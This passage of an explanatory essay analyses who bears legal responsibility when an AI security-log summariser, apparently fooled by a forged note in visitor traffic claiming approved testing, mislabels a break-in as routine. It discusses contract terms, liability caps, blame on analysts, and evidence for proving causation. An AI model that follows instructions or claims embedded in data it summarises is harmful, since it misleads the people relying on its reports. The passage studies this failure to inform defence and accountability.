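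|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer decides whether output suits its purpose and when a person should review it, and must check factual claims independently | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| OpenAI | Output may be inaccurate, and the customer must evaluate it, with human review where appropriate | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event |
| CrowdStrike | The products may not find every threat | Fees for the product concerned |

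The two model developers' terms call for independent checks of factual claims. A customer that checked every claim in a summary would have to read the original logs, and would save little time. The terms make commercial sense, because a developer can't know whether its model is being used for low-stakes writing or to assess break-ins. But they make the whole chain rely on a check that the last buyer may have bought the tool to avoid.

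Liability limits based on fees can leave the customer with most of a loss. In an invented example, the break-in costs the shop €2 million. The shop pays the SOC provider €120,000 a year, and the provider pays the tool vendor €60,000 a year. If every contract limits liability to one year's fees, the shop can recover at most €120,000 from the provider and bears at least 94% of the loss. The provider can then recover at most €60,000, or 3% of the loss, from the vendor that designed the tool.

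These limits do not bind a regulator or the shop's customers, who never signed the contracts. Courts may also refuse to apply them to deliberate wrongdoing or to gross negligence, which Delta alleges against CrowdStrike. A vendor that knew its tool followed instructions in forged notes, told nobody and advertised fully automatic triage would seriously risk losing the limits' protection. An ordinary failure to block a newly worded attack probably wouldn't be grossly negligent.

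### Three views of who should answer

Some argue that the deployer should be responsible because it chose to rely on the tool. The shop and its SOC know which data is at risk and how much damage a missed alert would do. They also decide whether a person reads the log before an alert closes. Banks bear this responsibility under DORA, and regulators have usually pursued the organisation that held the data. This approach is also practical because customers know whom to sue.

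The case for holding deployers responsible is weakened because they often can't see what they are relying on. Many SOCs use vendors' AI products unchanged. A small SOC can test a tool with planted notes, but it can't retrain the model or change how the vendor arranges the prompt.

The opposite view is that the vendor should be responsible, because the weakness is known and built into the product. The vendor can also fix it for every customer at once, as Google did when it removed clickable links from its log summaries. It costs society far less for one vendor to run a thousand tests than for a thousand customers to run them separately. If vendors never pay for successful attacks, they have little reason to spend money on a defence that buyers can't evaluate.

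One argument against making vendors pay for every successful attack is that they would in effect be insuring customers against something nobody can fully prevent. They would raise their prices or stop selling to small SOCs, which have the fewest analysts. Knowledge of the weakness also counts against the buyer, since by late 2026 a security company could hardly say it had never heard of prompt injection.

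The third view divides responsibility according to control. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the related argument that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

| Party | What it controlled | Precaution it could have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Its website code and test schedule | Fix the SQL flaw, and share the schedule with the SOC |
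| SOC provider | The rules for closing alerts, and staffing | Require a match in the test schedule before closing an alert as a test |
| Analyst | Whether to open the log | Open it, if the workload allowed |
| Tool vendor | How visitors' text reaches the model and the reader | Label the claim of approval as the visitor's own words |
| Model developer | The model's training and documentation | Train the model to question unsupported claims, and warn vendors about them |

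The attacker got in through a preventable flaw in the shop's own code (the first row), which is easy to forget in an argument about AI. Because of the false summary, the shop missed its chance to respond on 2 November, before the theft began.

This view gives the fairest result but also the most expensive lawsuit, because every party has a reason to blame the others. The GDPR partly solves the problem for people whose data is stolen. If the shop and its SOC provider are both responsible for the damage, a customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. No similar rule automatically covers the tool vendor or the model developer. Under current law and common contract terms, the deployer is therefore the first to be held responsible and bears most of the cost, however much control the vendor had.

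The Emerging Evaluations Project suggests addressing some questions of responsibility before purchase. Regulators and public buyers could ask for evidence that an organisation has tested its whole workflow with poisoned logs, because a model that behaves well in a chat window may fail once other software acts on its output. Organisations would also document where human review is compulsory and where a summary can trigger an action, which would make it much easier to establish what each party controlled after a failure.

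### Blaming the nearest human

The analyst who closed the alert is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned about this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputations of an automated system and the company behind it, by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little control over.

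One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had made mistakes but were also relying on misleading instruments.

The AI summary given to the analyst described the traffic as approved testing, but the system had recorded only a visitor's claim that it was. The terms of sale can make it easier to blame the analyst, since a clause requiring human review establishes in advance who is responsible for checking the summary. The Emerging Evaluations Project distinguishes human review in name from human review in practice, and warns that analysts under pressure may simply approve what the machine wrote.

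Defenders of personal duties reply that people take less care when nothing is expected of them. If an analyst can always blame the tool, the review becomes pointless, and a director who faces no consequences may never ask what the tool was tested on. A pilot, similarly, remains responsible for a flight on autopilot. NIS2 follows similar reasoning and requires boards to approve and oversee security measures so that managers cannot leave the subject to technicians.

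The reply is stronger for directors than for analysts. A board can pay for more staff, but an analyst with 150 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 3.2 minutes for each, however conscientious they are. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the analyst can properly check only 48. Elish's argument is compatible with blaming an analyst who ignores a clear rule despite having time to follow it. But experiments with security analysts suggest that automation bias affects careful people too, so an employer that shows analysts the AI verdict first shares responsibility for what they miss.

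A duty on the analyst is reasonable if it is specific and possible to fulfil, such as a duty to open the log whenever a summary includes a claim that somebody approved the activity. A general duty to "verify all AI output" mainly determines who gets blamed.

### Records that would show what happened

To apportion responsibility, a court would need to know what each party saw and could have done. The closed ticket and the final summary won't show that. The useful records are:

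- the original log line, before any software shortened or cleaned it, and the exact text that the model received
- the log entries that the tool retrieved, and the rules it used to choose them
- the instructions to the model, its version and its settings
- the summary as the analyst saw it, with any warning or source label
- what the analyst opened, when, and the reason given for closing the alert
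- the SOC's closing rules and workload that day
- earlier tests with planted text, the vendor's warnings, and what managers did about them

With the first three items, an expert could run the tool again with and without the forged note. One rerun would prove little, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the expert makes 100 runs of each kind, and the tool calls the attack routine 70 times with the note and 4 times without it. If the note never prevents a mistake, the chance that it caused this one is

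(0.70 − 0.04) ÷ 0.70 = 94%

That figure would satisfy an English or American civil court, which asks whether something is more likely than not, though many other European courts require greater certainty. If a weaker tool made the same mistake in 50 of 100 runs with the note and 40 of 100 without it, the figure would be 20%. The claim that an attacker manipulated the tool would look doubtful, and the better complaint would be that the SOC relied on a tool that missed 40% of such attacks even without the note.

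The calculation covers only the first link in the causal chain. The court would also need to decide whether the analyst would have escalated an accurate summary, and whether the SOC would then have acted before the theft began on 3 November. Past response times would help answer the second question, as they did when the ICO investigated Capita.

Rerunning the model depends on the vendor keeping the old version available. Vendors regularly replace hosted models, and a lawsuit may begin years after the incident. A SOC could ask in its contract for advance notice of model changes and for access to the old version during a dispute. If the vendor still withdraws the model, the stored inputs and outputs will show what happened, but not how often the model would respond the same way again.

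The law gives limited help with keeping these records. The AI Act's six-month rule for logs applies only to high-risk systems. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the EU's AI Office has been able since July 2026 to order companies to preserve data and documents, but only to check compliance with the AI Act and only for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The GDPR requires companies to document every personal data breach, but it also forbids them to keep personal data longer than necessary. Since logs contain names and addresses, a SOC needs to decide in advance how long to keep them and why.

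The preserved log line still contains the attacker's note. If lawyers ask an AI tool to summarise the case file, the tool may also report that the shop had approved the test.
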